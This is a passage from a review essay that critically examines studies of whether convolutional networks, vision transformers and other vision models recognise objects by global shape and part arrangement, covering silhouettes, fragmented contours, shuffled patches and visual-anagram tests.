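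Portilla and Simoncelli's texture statistics can predict fMRI responses to natural scenes in both early visual areas and category-selective ones, without any training on object recognition. In *Diverse deep neural networks all predict human inferior temporal cortex well, after training and fitting*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) found that networks with very different architectures predicted human brain responses equally well, once trained and with their features fitted to the data. We can't tell from such prediction scores which of those networks, if any, is sensitive to arrangement.

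Prediction scores are also a poor guide to how a network represents texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* reports that, across the CNNs it examined, the quality of a network's texture representation did not correlate with standard measures of its agreement with biological vision. To learn whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts as people do, a researcher has to vary that arrangement and compare the network's choices with people's.

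## Silhouettes and outlines with altered parts

A silhouette fills an object's shape with one flat colour, and an outline drawing keeps only the line around it. Neither has a surface texture, so a classifier that reliably names such objects must be using shape. It could be using local shape, such as the claw of a hammer, or global shape, such as the claw's position at the end of a long handle. To test which, researchers move the parts without changing their contours, or alter the contour's fine detail while keeping the overall form.

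A network may fail on an ordinary silhouette only because of domain shift. Comparing two altered versions of the same silhouette is more informative because both are unfamiliar to the network.

### Objects without their usual surface

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19 after ordinary ImageNet training. They were concerned about what they call the latency problem: a network that follows texture in photographs may still encode shape, and this might only become apparent once the stronger cue is gone. Their first four experiments therefore replaced or removed the objects' usual surfaces. Pilot tests confirmed that people could easily name the objects. VGG-19, the better of the two networks, did much worse:

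| Images | Number | Correct shape label ranked first | Correct shape label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Outlines | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 12 | 20 |

The filled silhouettes, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, resemble those that Geirhos and colleagues used as a control for their style-transfer images. VGG-19's top prediction matched the texture in only 4 of the 40 images and usually matched neither the texture nor the shape. For instance, it classified an airplane with otter fur as "hatchet". VGG-19 gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of 20 manufactured objects but for only 3 of 20 animals.

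The glass figurine images were photographs of real ornaments. Many of VGG-19's wrong answers were glass or metal kitchen items, such as "water jug" for a peacock, so the glass seems to have acted as a misleading texture. VGG-19 included the correct label in its top five for one glass grand piano, but it failed on five other glass pianos with much the same overall shape.

The networks did no better on outlines, even though outlines have no misleading surface. "Envelope" was among VGG-19's top five answers for 19 of the 40 outlines, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white. The networks did much better on black silhouettes. When Baker and colleagues traced outlines from the same silhouettes, VGG-19 classified only 3 of the 40 correctly, so the choice of objects doesn't explain the difference.

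Changing the colour of the silhouettes also reduced the number of correct top-five answers, from 20 to 9 for red shapes on white and to 7 for white shapes on black, although the contours were identical. Flat black is evidently a surface cue itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that black shapes may resemble backlit objects in the training photographs. A silhouette removes texture but not every surface property, so a low score can't be attributed entirely to poor use of shape.

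The errors on black silhouettes led Baker and colleagues to a more specific hypothesis, that VGG-19 uses short stretches of contour but not the way they fit together. The network labelled a porcupine "bald eagle", perhaps because spines and feathers have similar edges. Its top answers for a bear drawn mostly with straight lines included "warplane" and "studio couch". The hypothesis would also explain why the network did better on manufactured objects, since the claw of a hammer is distinctive while the legs of many mammals look alike.

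### Scrambled parts and sawtooth edges

To test this hypothesis, Baker and colleagues chose six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly by the top-five criterion: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made two versions of each. One had its parts rearranged, which destroyed the overall form but kept most of the local contour. The other kept the overall form but had a sawtooth edge. Ten students saw the rearranged versions and ten others saw the sawtooth versions, mixed with 24 unaltered silhouettes of other objects, and wrote down what they saw.

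VGG-19 still had the correct label in its top five for five of the six scrambled objects. The exception was the shirt, for which it gave "sweatshirt". People named only 28% of the scrambled objects after seeing them for one second (the paper's text gives 23%, but its figures for the individual objects average 28%), and 37% with unlimited time. On the objects with sawtooth edges, VGG-19 got none of the six right and ranked the correct label 96th on average, while people named 92% after one second and 97% with unlimited time.

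Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If people and the network had differed only on the scrambled images, scrambling might have been a more severe alteration that one of them tolerated better. That would not explain why each alteration harms one and largely spares the other.

Six objects and one network are a small basis for the title's general claim about deep convolutional networks. The network gave a correct answer for five objects in the scrambled version but not in the sawtooth version, and for none in the reverse pattern. If both alterations were equally harmful to the network, all five differences would point the same way, in one direction or the other, about once in 16 times (2 × 1/2⁵).

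The scoring also favoured the network on the scrambled images. VGG-19 had five guesses, all from a fixed list of objects, while people gave one answer and could say that the picture showed no real object. Every participant pointed out that the scrambled shapes were not true examples of their categories, and one described the violin as pieces of a broken guitar. Some of the difference may therefore come from people's freedom to reject a scrambled image rather than from an inability to tell which object its parts came from.

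The sawtooth edge removed the old local pattern but also introduced a new one. VGG-19's answers included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, so the jagged edge may have worked as evidence of curly fur. This still fits the idea that the network depends on local detail, but the score of zero doesn't measure how well it could use global shape if local detail were uninformative rather than misleading.

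Baker and colleagues conclude that these networks have no access to global shape. That may be too strong, because in their own results VGG-19 gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability, on average, when the parts were in place as when they were scrambled. Damage to the contours from scrambling could explain part of that difference, but the arrangement of the parts may also have contributed.

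### Frankenstein silhouettes

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) altered a set of animal silhouettes in a simpler and more uniform way. According to Doshi and colleagues, Baker and Elder cut each silhouette along its horizontal midline, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. For a bear that faces left, this puts the hind legs under the head. The contours of the head, back and legs survive, but the relation between the upper and lower halves changes. York University, where Elder works, calls the altered silhouettes "Frankensteins" in its announcement of the study.

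*Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception* (Baker, 2022) tested configural sensitivity, or sensitivity to how local features combine into a whole. Its public data list whole, fragmented and Frankenstein versions of the images. A classifier that only collects local contour features should do about as well on a Frankenstein as on the whole animal, whereas one that uses the whole form should do worse on the Frankenstein. Baker and Elder concluded that deep networks do not capture human configural sensitivity.

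Doshi and colleagues object that flipping the bottom half of a shape left to right changes nothing if that half is symmetric. The flip also changes little for an animal whose front and hind legs look similar. A small drop in accuracy on such shapes would therefore be weak evidence about the classifier. Doshi and colleagues add that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. For example, a silhouette has no eyes or inner markings whose positions could show that the two halves no longer match.

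### Training networks on relations between elements

Training on ImageNet labels may do little to make a network learn how separate elements relate. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, therefore took AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on such relations directly. In one version, they let only the weights leading to the final output change, which tests whether the existing features already contain the relation in a usable form. In the other, they let all the weights change.

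One task was to decide whether two closed shapes were the same, regardless of their size and position. The experimenters made 20 irregular, rounded shapes and used them in 20,000 training images. When its earlier features stayed fixed, AlexNet reached only 54.4% accuracy on held-out images, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It reached 82.2% when all the weights could change. ResNet-50 reached only 56.0% even after much longer training.

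The held-out images used the same 20 shapes, so AlexNet could have learned which combinations of features went with "same" without learning what sameness is. Its accuracy fell to 58% on 60 images of new shapes of the same general kind, a score that guessing could plausibly produce. For pairs of rectangles, it answered "same" every time. Six students learned the task from 150 of the training images, with feedback but no explanation of the rule. They reached about 90% accuracy after the first 50 trials and did not do significantly worse on new shapes or on rectangles.

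In the enclosure task, a red dot lay either inside or outside the only closed contour in an image cluttered with open ones. AlexNet reached 74.0% on held-out images when all its weights could change, and ResNet-50 reached 99.8%. A dot inside a small closed contour is always close to that contour, so the networks could have relied on closeness instead of enclosure. When Baker and colleagues tested contours with different outlines, accuracy fell to about 66%, still above chance. They also enlarged the closed contour so that a dot could be inside it but far from its edge. They concluded from their follow-up tests that the networks had not learned enclosure.

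The last task depended on which of two polygons had more sides. The networks learned it for polygons with three to five sides but performed at chance for polygons with six to ten. People learned all three relations from relatively few examples and applied them to new displays.

The 2023 paper also describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which networks were given further training to separate squares from circles. The networks classified a square with sides made of small curves as a circle, and a circle made of small corners as a square. The training had evidently taught them which local contours went with each label, because they could classify the training images without learning anything more.

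These experiments show that good accuracy on familiar shapes is weak evidence that a network has learned a relation. They are less conclusive about what convolutional networks can learn, because people had a lifetime's experience of judging sameness, while the networks had to infer the rule from only 20 shapes. Baker and colleagues expect that more varied training would extend performance only to shapes resembling the training set, but they did not test this. It is also puzzling that ResNet-50 did far worse than AlexNet on sameness but far better on enclosure. The enclosure result means that its failure on sameness can't reflect a general inability to relate a dot or contour to its surroundings.

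### Objects broken into fragments

An outline can also remain recognisable after losing most of its line. People join separate fragments into a continuous contour, an ability called contour integration. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 models in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*. They used photographs of everyday objects, four in each of 12 categories, including truck, cup, banana and sewing machine. A program extracted the contours and replaced them with separate elements, either short line segments that followed the contour or phosphenes, which are small dots with no direction. The number of elements ranged from 12% to 100% of the maximum that fitted along the contours without overlapping.

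Each participant saw either the segments or the dots. The images appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and participants then chose one of the 12 categories, so chance accuracy was 8.3%. To test how the models themselves classified the fragments, Lonnqvist and colleagues matched the existing labels of 621 models with ImageNet outputs to the 12 categories. To test what information the models' features contained, they also trained a linear classifier, or decoder, for every model on the last features before the output, using 120 new images at each level of fragmentation.

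Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of x, the percentage of elements present. The fitted curves for people and for the pre-trained models were:

- people: 0.29 log x − 0.51
- models with their own labels: 0.04 log x − 0.03
- models with a fitted decoder: 0.09 log x + 0.03

With natural logarithms, these curves give the following accuracies:

| Elements present | People | Models with their own labels | Models with a fitted decoder |
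|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

With very few elements, people did no better than the average model with a decoder, but the two differed in how much they improved with more elements. Most models, like people, did well on the complete contour images, so the lack of surface texture alone cannot explain the models' failure on the fragments.

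Models trained on more images tended to be more accurate, which the averages don't show. Across all 1,038 models with fitted decoders, accuracy correlated at 0.81 with training set size, but only at 0.33 with computation per image. Architecture mattered relatively little. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, came close to human accuracy without any fitting, so not all neural networks have this difficulty.

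Lonnqvist and colleagues define integration bias as accuracy with segments minus accuracy with dots. A model that recognises 60% of the objects drawn with segments and 50% of those drawn with dots has an integration bias of 10 percentage points. People did better with segments, and so did the models on average, though by less. In a subset of 50 models, integration bias correlated at 0.67 with top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and almost equally with accuracy on the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C.

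They interpret this as evidence that contour integration underlies good object recognition. A correlation of 0.67 means that one measure accounts for about 45% of the variation in the other, but training data could produce much of this relation. Models with larger training sets had higher integration bias (a correlation of 0.59), and such models also tend to classify photographs better. Some correlation between integration bias and accuracy on the fragmented objects is also almost inevitable, because a model that guesses on both segments and dots has a bias of about zero, and only models that recognise at least some of the objects can have a larger one.

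A model that classifies segments better than dots does not necessarily join the segments into a contour. Each segment shows the contour's direction at one point, which a dot does not, and the model could use those directions as separate local evidence. A stronger test would keep the segments in place and rotate each one out of line with the contour, so that only their alignment changed.

To go beyond correlations, Lonnqvist and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 on fragmented images together with ordinary ones. These networks became better at recognising fragments, slightly worse at recognising colour photographs, and reached a higher shape bias on the style-transfer conflict images than the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Training on complete contours had little or no effect, so the change did not come merely from seeing line drawings. Adding only the images made of dots also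 raised shape bias above that of the Stylized-ImageNet network, so the increase did not require line segments in the training images.

### Networks that do respond to shape

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, two years before the experiments with scrambled silhouettes. They showed pictures of 61 common objects to people and to three CNNs, including VGG-19. The networks named 80% to 90% of the colour pictures correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 15 points for greyscale versions and by another 30 for silhouettes, to around 40%. People saw each picture for a tenth of a second and chose from 657 names. They also did considerably worse on silhouettes, but remained more accurate than the networks.

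Kubilius and colleagues regarded this as robust recognition from shape, because the networks had never trained on such drawings. Baker and colleagues later obtained similar results with their own silhouettes and emphasised the gap between network and human performance. Both descriptions fit the results. Accuracy of 40% is far above chance for a network with 1,000 labels, so the network must have used contours to some extent, but the score does not show whether it used the whole outline or a few distinctive parts.

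Another experiment by Kubilius and colleagues used nine invented shapes, each combining one of three overall proportions (tall, square or wide) with one of three kinds of contour (spiky, smooth or made of cube-like blocks). People judged shapes with the same kind of contour to be more alike than shapes with the same proportions. The deep networks' outputs grouped the shapes in the same way, whereas simpler image-processing models mostly grouped them by pixel overlap. Kubilius and colleagues call the people's grouping "perceived shape". However, spikes and smooth curves are local features, while proportions belong to the overall form, so the networks' agreement with people here mainly concerns local shape.

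Their strongest evidence that the networks use less local properties came from geons, simple solid forms that some theories treat as the building blocks of objects. For each of 22 geons, they compared two changes. One altered a property that tends to survive a change of viewpoint, such as whether two edges are parallel or converge. The other altered only a measurement, such as the degree of curvature, and changed the image by at least as much. People notice the first kind of change more readily, and the networks' features also changed more for it in well over the 50% of cases expected by chance. Parallelism is a relation between two edges, although those edges may lie close together in a small form. The networks tended to make mistakes when the main axis changed from straight to curved, a difference to which people are consistently sensitive.

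Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested arrangement more directly in two CNNs trained to identify people. They edited photographs of 48 women's faces. Some edits moved the eyes closer together or further apart, or moved the mouth up or down. Others replaced the eyes or mouth with another woman's. They compared opposite edits of the same face, such as close-set with wide-set eyes, or one borrowed mouth with another, by measuring the cosine distance between the lists of 512 numbers that the network produced for the two pictures.

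Both networks' features differed more after changes in spacing than after changes in the eyes or mouth themselves. The spacing edits had also changed the images more, so Strehle and colleagues calculated the same distance directly from the pixels. The distance was larger in the networks' features than in the pixels for changed spacing, but about the same in both for changed eyes or mouths. The networks had therefore amplified the differences in spacing.

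This is good evidence that convolutional networks can be sensitive to spatial arrangement. It is weaker evidence that spacing affects these networks more than features do, because the spacing and feature edits were not comparable in size. The experimenters adjusted the spacing by eye until the change was just noticeable, whereas the difference between two mouths taken from other faces depended on which faces were used. No participants judged the edited faces, so the relative effects of spacing and features may differ from those in human perception.

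### Whether task, training or stimulus explains the disagreement

The disagreement between Kubilius and colleagues and the 2018 experiments is mainly about what "shape" means. Both found that VGG-19 recognised some silhouettes. Kubilius and colleagues treated this as human-like sensitivity to shape, while the 2018 experiments tested whether the sensitivity extended to the arrangement of parts. A network that responds to spikes, claws and curved edges would be consistent with nearly all the results from both.

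The face results are harder to explain this way, because the distance between the eyes is a matter of arrangement. Strehle and colleagues attribute the difference to what the networks had to learn. An object classifier has to label houses the same way wherever their windows are, so the windows' exact spacing is of little use. All faces, by contrast, have eyes, a nose and a mouth in the same basic order, and small differences in spacing help tell people apart. This explanation is plausible, and it also fits the results for squares and circles, where networks learned only as much about shape as the labels required.

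Strehle and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by running the same edited faces through a network trained only on objects, so the stimuli and the measures could also account for part of the difference. Moving a mouth slightly in a natural photograph is a far smaller change than rearranging the pieces of a camel silhouette. Strehle and colleagues also counted a change in a network's features as sensitivity, whereas the 2018 experiments scored the network's labels. By that weaker standard, VGG-19 could also count as sensitive, since scrambling lowered the probability of the correct label even though the label usually stayed in the top five.

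The amount and variety of training data probably also matter. The networks of 2016 and 2018 were trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, while the most accurate models on fragmented contours were often trained on hundreds of millions or billions. Larger training sets usually come with other changes, including captions instead of category labels, so the correlation across models does not show that quantity alone is responsible. Lonnqvist and colleagues also suggest that the content of the pictures may be responsible, since photographers tend to show objects whole and unobstructed, whereas people constantly see objects partly hidden behind others.

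Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, found direct evidence that the size of the gap between people and networks depends on the stimulus. They made 120,000 images of three-dimensional object models with substituted textures, some with shading and shadows and some without. People classified the shapes much better than any of the networks did, and the gap was larger when only the external contour showed the shape. Tests with flat silhouettes may therefore overstate how badly networks recognise shape in photographs. Shading helped people mainly with unusual viewpoints and networks mostly with typical ones. Baker and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while networks use it as another surface cue. The accuracies alone don't establish this, since networks could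 also gain more from typical views because their training photographs contained more of them.

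## Different objects built from the same patches

The simplest way to change the arrangement of a photograph is to cut it into squares and shuffle them. If a classifier still labels the shuffled image correctly, it didn't rely on the original arrangement for that image. A failure is harder to interpret, because shuffling breaks up the object but also creates straight edges along every seam. Those edges alone may cause a network to fail if its training images contained none like them. Doshi and colleagues reduced this problem by generating pairs of images in which the same sixteen squares form one animal in one order and a different animal in another.

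### Shuffled patches and vision transformers

Early studies of vision transformers used shuffling to test whether these networks benefit from the long-range interactions their architecture allows. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) shuffled ImageNet photographs using grids of different sizes. DeiT, a family of ViTs trained on ImageNet, lost less accuracy than the CNNs. Its accuracy on shuffled images was highest when the shuffled squares matched the 196 patches into which the network divides an image. A shuffle on that grid moves the patches without cutting any of them, so part of the accuracy loss on other grids must come from damage to the patches' contents.

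A ViT gets a patch's location from its position embedding, a location-specific list of numbers added to the patch's own list. Without position embeddings, attention treats the patches as an unordered set, so moving whole patches cannot change the answer. Naseer and colleagues found that a ViT without them still classified ImageNet photographs reasonably well. In the same study, ViTs had a higher shape bias than CNNs of similar size, meaning they chose shape more often in cue conflicts, and they also lost less accuracy when the arrangement was gone.

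In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) shuffled photographs only along the network's own patch grid, so every input patch stayed intact. ViTs still classified the shuffled photographs far more accurately than the 0.1% expected from guessing, sometimes with high confidence, although Qin and colleagues considered most of the pictures unrecognisable to people.

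A ViT-B/16 trained only on shuffled photographs reached 79.1% accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs, only 5 points below the same network with ordinary training. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet categories, the gap was 17 points. The arrangement of patches seems to add little when the test images resemble the training photographs, and more when their surfaces look different.

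These results are good evidence that the ViTs of 2021 could name many objects without the arrangement of their parts. They can't measure how well a network uses arrangement, because that would require interpreting its failures. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, had this problem with an earlier measure based on shuffling. They compared a network's internal response to a photograph with its responses to altered copies. Their index was the average similarity for moved, rotated and resized copies minus the similarity for shuffled ones. A network scored well if shuffling changed its response a lot, but that change could also come from a strong reaction to the seams between the shuffled pieces.

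### How one set of patches forms two animals

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. At each step, a neural network receives the noisy image and a text prompt, and predicts which part of the image is noise. Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, used this process to make images that change their subject when someone rearranges them. For a wolf and an elephant, each step works as follows:

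1. The network predicts the noise in the current image, given the prompt for a wolf.
2. The program moves the squares of the image into the second order, and the network predicts the noise again, given the prompt for an elephant.
3. The program moves the squares of the second prediction back, so that both predictions refer to the same pixels.
4. It averages the two predictions and removes some of that noise from the image.

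If z is the noisy image, Π the rearrangement, Π⁻¹ its reverse, and y₁ and y₂ the two prompts, the combined prediction is

ε = ½ [ε(z, y₁) + Π⁻¹ ε(Πz, y₂)].

In a simple example, an image has four squares, A, B, C and D, with one noise value each. For the wolf view, the predicted noise is 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.3 for D. The elephant view puts the squares in the order C, A, D, B, and the predictions in that order are 0.3, 0.0, 0.5 and 0.2. Returned to the original order, they are 0.0 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.5 for D. Averaging the two predictions for each square gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Each square is therefore a compromise between fitting its position in the wolf and fitting a different position in the elephant.

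The method doesn't work for every transformation. A diffusion model needs noise with independent, normally distributed values, and Geng and colleagues proved that a linear transformation preserves this distribution only if it is orthogonal. Orthogonal transformations include rotations, reflections and every reordering of pixels, so the method works for moving squares. Blending neighbouring pixels would change the noise distribution.

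Doshi and colleagues adapted the procedure, but the formula in both their preprint and the published version uses the first category's prompt for both predictions. This is almost certainly a misprint, because their text assigns the second prediction to the second category, Geng and colleagues give each view its own prompt, and the printed formula would produce the same animal twice. The formula also adds the predictions without halving the sum, which would double the estimated noise whenever the two agree, so the program presumably averages or rescales them.

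Each prompt described a painting of one of nine animals (bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle or wolf) in simple black paint on a grey background. The diffusion model produced a 64-pixel image, and a second stage enlarged it to 256 pixels. A 4×4 grid divides the enlarged image into sixteen pieces, each 64 pixels wide. The main set contains 72 pairs, which is also the number of ordered pairings of nine different animals (9 × 8).

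Both predictions influence every step, so the pieces can fit together in both orders, and neither image has to look like a cut-up version of the other. However, *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) reports that conflicts between the two views can fuse their contents in a rigid, unnatural way. The problem is worse in models that work on compressed codes than in models that work directly on pixels, like the one Doshi and colleagues used.

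### The Configural Shape Score

A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. Over N pairs, the Configural Shape Score (CSS) is

CSS = (1/N) Σ_i 1[f(x_i⁽¹⁾) = y_i⁽¹⁾ and f(x_i⁽²⁾) = y_i⁽²⁾],

where f(x) is the network's answer for image x, y is the correct label, and the bracket counts as 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise.

A classifier that guessed at random among the nine animals would get both images in a pair right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%, which is roughly one pair in the whole set. A classifier that received the sixteen pieces as an unordered collection would score zero, because it would have to give both images the same label and the correct labels differ. It could still label one image of every pair correctly and reach 50% accuracy on single images, which is why Doshi and colleagues count pairs.

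In practice, the two images don't match perfectly. The networks receive only the central 224 of the 256 pixels in each direction, which removes about 23% of the picture, all of it from the outer pieces. A piece that sits in a corner in one image and near the centre in the other is therefore whole in only one of them. Doshi and colleagues also mention rotating the pieces, although their formal definition includes only moving them. Rotation would also change the local features, since a vertical edge would become horizontal. A classifier that ignores arrangement could occasionally exploit such differences, so a score slightly above zero is only weak evidence that a classifier uses arrangement.

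### Scores of 86 models

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. They took the highest ImageNet output within each of the nine animal categories and counted the category with the largest value as the network's answer. The table lists some of the results, with the scores converted to numbers of pairs.

| Network | Trained on | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | CSS | Correct pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
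| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images alone | 84.1% | 61.1% | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% | 17 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel fields | Category labels | 61.3% | 5.5% | 4 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel fields | Category labels | 55.1% | 1.4% | 1 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel fields | Category labels | 41.4% | 2.8% | 2 |

SigLIP and the label-trained ViT-B/16 have similar architectures and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. ImageNet accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a network can tell two arrangements apart.

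For the human comparison, participants saw each of the 144 images for 750 milliseconds, then a noise mask for 500 milliseconds, and clicked on one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues describe this as a small laboratory experiment and plot the result as a reference line, which the best networks approach. That line is better treated as a rough benchmark than as a precise estimate of human ability.

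The weaker networks use arrangement in some pairs, but much less reliably than the best ones do. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, or 12 pairs, where guessing would produce about one. In *When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract on the same models, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) write that label-trained CNNs and ViTs "fail" this test, which is stronger than these scores support. Scoring by pairs also makes the gap between networks look wider. If a network's errors on the two images were independent, a score of 23.6% would correspond to 49% accuracy on single images, and 77.8% to 88%.

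How a ViT encodes position also matters. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned embedding for each absolute location. In other versions, attention depends on the distance and direction between two patches. Doshi and colleagues tested five such versions trained on category labels, which scored from 38.9% to 52.8%, compared with 23.6% for the standard one. They attribute the gain to position encoding but don't establish that the networks were otherwise trained the same way. Even so, a score above 50% shows that training on category labels does not by itself prevent a network from distinguishing arrangements.

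### Shape bias rises while the score barely changes

Across the 86 networks, CSS had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues used a corrected version of shape bias for this comparison:

√(N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)) × √(N_shape / N_total).

The second factor lowers the score of a network that seldom identifies the shape. Kim and colleagues give an example of two models with the same shape bias of 0.8, whose corrected scores are 0.25 for the weaker model and 0.8 for the stronger one.

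Even with this correction, three methods that raise shape bias had little or no effect on CSS: training on stylised images, adversarial training, and top-k sparsity, which passes on only the strongest activations in each layer. Stylised training greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias but raised the 2024 index only from 0.242 to 0.250. Adversarial training increased shape bias by 0.511 and the index by 0.08. Sparsity increased shape bias by 0.468 and lowered the index by 0.05.

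The index can count sensitivity to seams as sensitivity to arrangement, and CSS depends on how well a network recognises paintings. Since the two measures have different weaknesses but agree, neither weakness is likely to have produced the pattern. The pattern also fits the results of Wen and colleagues, whose stylised network had a high shape bias but was poor at distinguishing photographs from their scrambled versions.

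Doshi and colleagues also raised shape bias without changing the networks, by using conflict images with no background texture, so the misleading texture covered only the object. Shape bias rose across the 86 networks by about as much as stylised training had raised it on the usual images. This supports Burgert and colleagues' objection that the area the texture covers influences the result.

### Blocking attention between distant patches

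To find out how a network solves the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues interfered with attention inside DINOv2-B/14, whose 14-pixel patches are much smaller than the 64-pixel puzzle pieces. The experiment had four steps:

1. Run the intact network on the images and record its class token, which it uses to produce the final answer.
2. Choose one attention block and limit which patches can influence each other there. In the "attend inside" condition, a patch receives information only from patches within one or two steps, counted along rows and columns. In the "attend outside" condition, it receives information only from patches further away. The class token can still draw on every patch.
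3. Run the rest of the network normally, then measure the cosine similarity between the new class token and the original one, and recalculate CSS.
4. Repeat this for other blocks.

"Attend outside", which confines attention to distant patches, should disrupt the network if it needs mainly nearby information at a given block, while "attend inside", which confines attention to nearby patches, should disrupt it if it needs distant information. "Attend inside" changed the class token substantially and lowered CSS, most of all in the middle blocks, while "attend outside" had almost no effect. Blocking distant patches mattered less in the label-trained ViT-B/16, which had a much lower CSS to begin with.

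Doshi and colleagues conclude that interactions beyond two patches are necessary and sufficient for the score. But away from the edges of the image, only 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself, so "attend inside" blocks about 95% of the patches and "attend outside" about 5%. Some of the difference in score between the two conditions may come from how much information the network lost rather than from how far away it was. A mask that blocked 95% of the patches at random would help to separate these effects.

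Long-range interactions can also occur within a single puzzle piece. Two patches that are three steps apart in the same row have centres 42 pixels apart and can belong to the same 64-pixel piece. Each piece has the same content in both images, so interactions inside it can't distinguish the animals by themselves. Masks that followed the borders of the pieces would test more directly whether a model uses their arrangement.

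Blocking interactions in one block at a time may also miss effects in a deep network, because other blocks can pass on the same information. Doshi and colleagues therefore blocked interactions beyond two patches in every block before a chosen point, or in every block after it, in four sizes of DINOv2. The class token changed most when the blocked range included the middle blocks. This makes it more credible that distant information matters most at that stage, but the imbalance between the masks remains. In their 2026 abstract, they add that in networks with high CSS, information about position stays intact into the deeper layers while the content of each patch comes to reflect its surroundings.

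CNNs have no attention to block, so Doshi and colleagues compared internal responses to three kinds of image pair, with 60 pairs of each:

- the same pieces forming different animals
- different pieces forming different animals
- different pieces forming the same animal

In EVA-CLIP G/14, a caption-trained ViT with a CSS of 77.8%, shared pieces made two images similar in the early layers. By the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference, and images of the same animal were the most similar. In ResNet-50, images with the same pieces remained the most similar through the last layer. Across all the networks, CSS correlated at −0.70 with the influence of shared pieces in the last layer and at 0.80 with the influence of the animal. Some of this correlation is almost inevitable, because a network that represents the animal clearly will also tend to classify it correctly. The layer-by-layer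 comparison is more informative because it shows where the influence of the pieces fades.

### Recognising an animal from the joins

A network might solve an anagram without relating distant parts, because the edges of adjoining pieces form new local patterns that differ between the two images. For example, two pieces might form an ear where they meet. BagNets are a useful control because they can use these patterns but cannot relate distant regions. They score 1.4% to 5.5%, close to chance, and Doshi and colleagues conclude that details at the joins are not enough to solve the anagrams.

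The BagNet with 33-pixel receptive fields did slightly better than chance. It got four of the 72 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. Small patterns at the joins or cropping differences may therefore be enough to identify a few animals, but they are unlikely to explain the 56 pairs that SigLIP got right.

The BagNet control covers only very small regions, since its 33-pixel field is about half as wide as a puzzle piece. Two neighbouring pieces measure 128 by 64 pixels, which is enough room for a whole head. A network that recognised the elephant's head across one join and ignored the rest of the body would pass both the test and the BagNet control. It would be using the arrangement of two pieces, but not the form of the whole animal. Testing networks with receptive fields of 64 or 128 pixels would show how much of the score depends on combinations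 of this size.

### Correlations with other tests

Doshi and colleagues also compared CSS with four other tests of the same 86 networks. The first measures accuracy on noisy images, and the second measures how much a network relies on the object instead of the background. The third swaps the Fourier phases of two images to test how much a network depends on phase. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, and the phase of a wave determines where its peaks fall, which largely fixes the positions of edges. The fourth adds noise at different scales of detail to find the range of scales a network needs for recognition.

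| Test | Correlation with CSS | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to noise | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Reliance on object over background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Dependence on phase | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Range of detail needed for recognition | 0.83 | 0.55 |

CSS was the better predictor on every test, and the differences were statistically significant. However, the calculation treats the 86 networks as independent, and they aren't. For example, eight are versions of DINOv2, and ten are ResNet-50s that differ only in the strength of adversarial training. Large and varied training sets could also improve a network's performance on noise, backgrounds and anagrams. The correlations make CSS a useful summary of which networks do well on difficult images, but they don't show that using arrangement makes a network robust.

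### Paintings, training data and ordinary photographs

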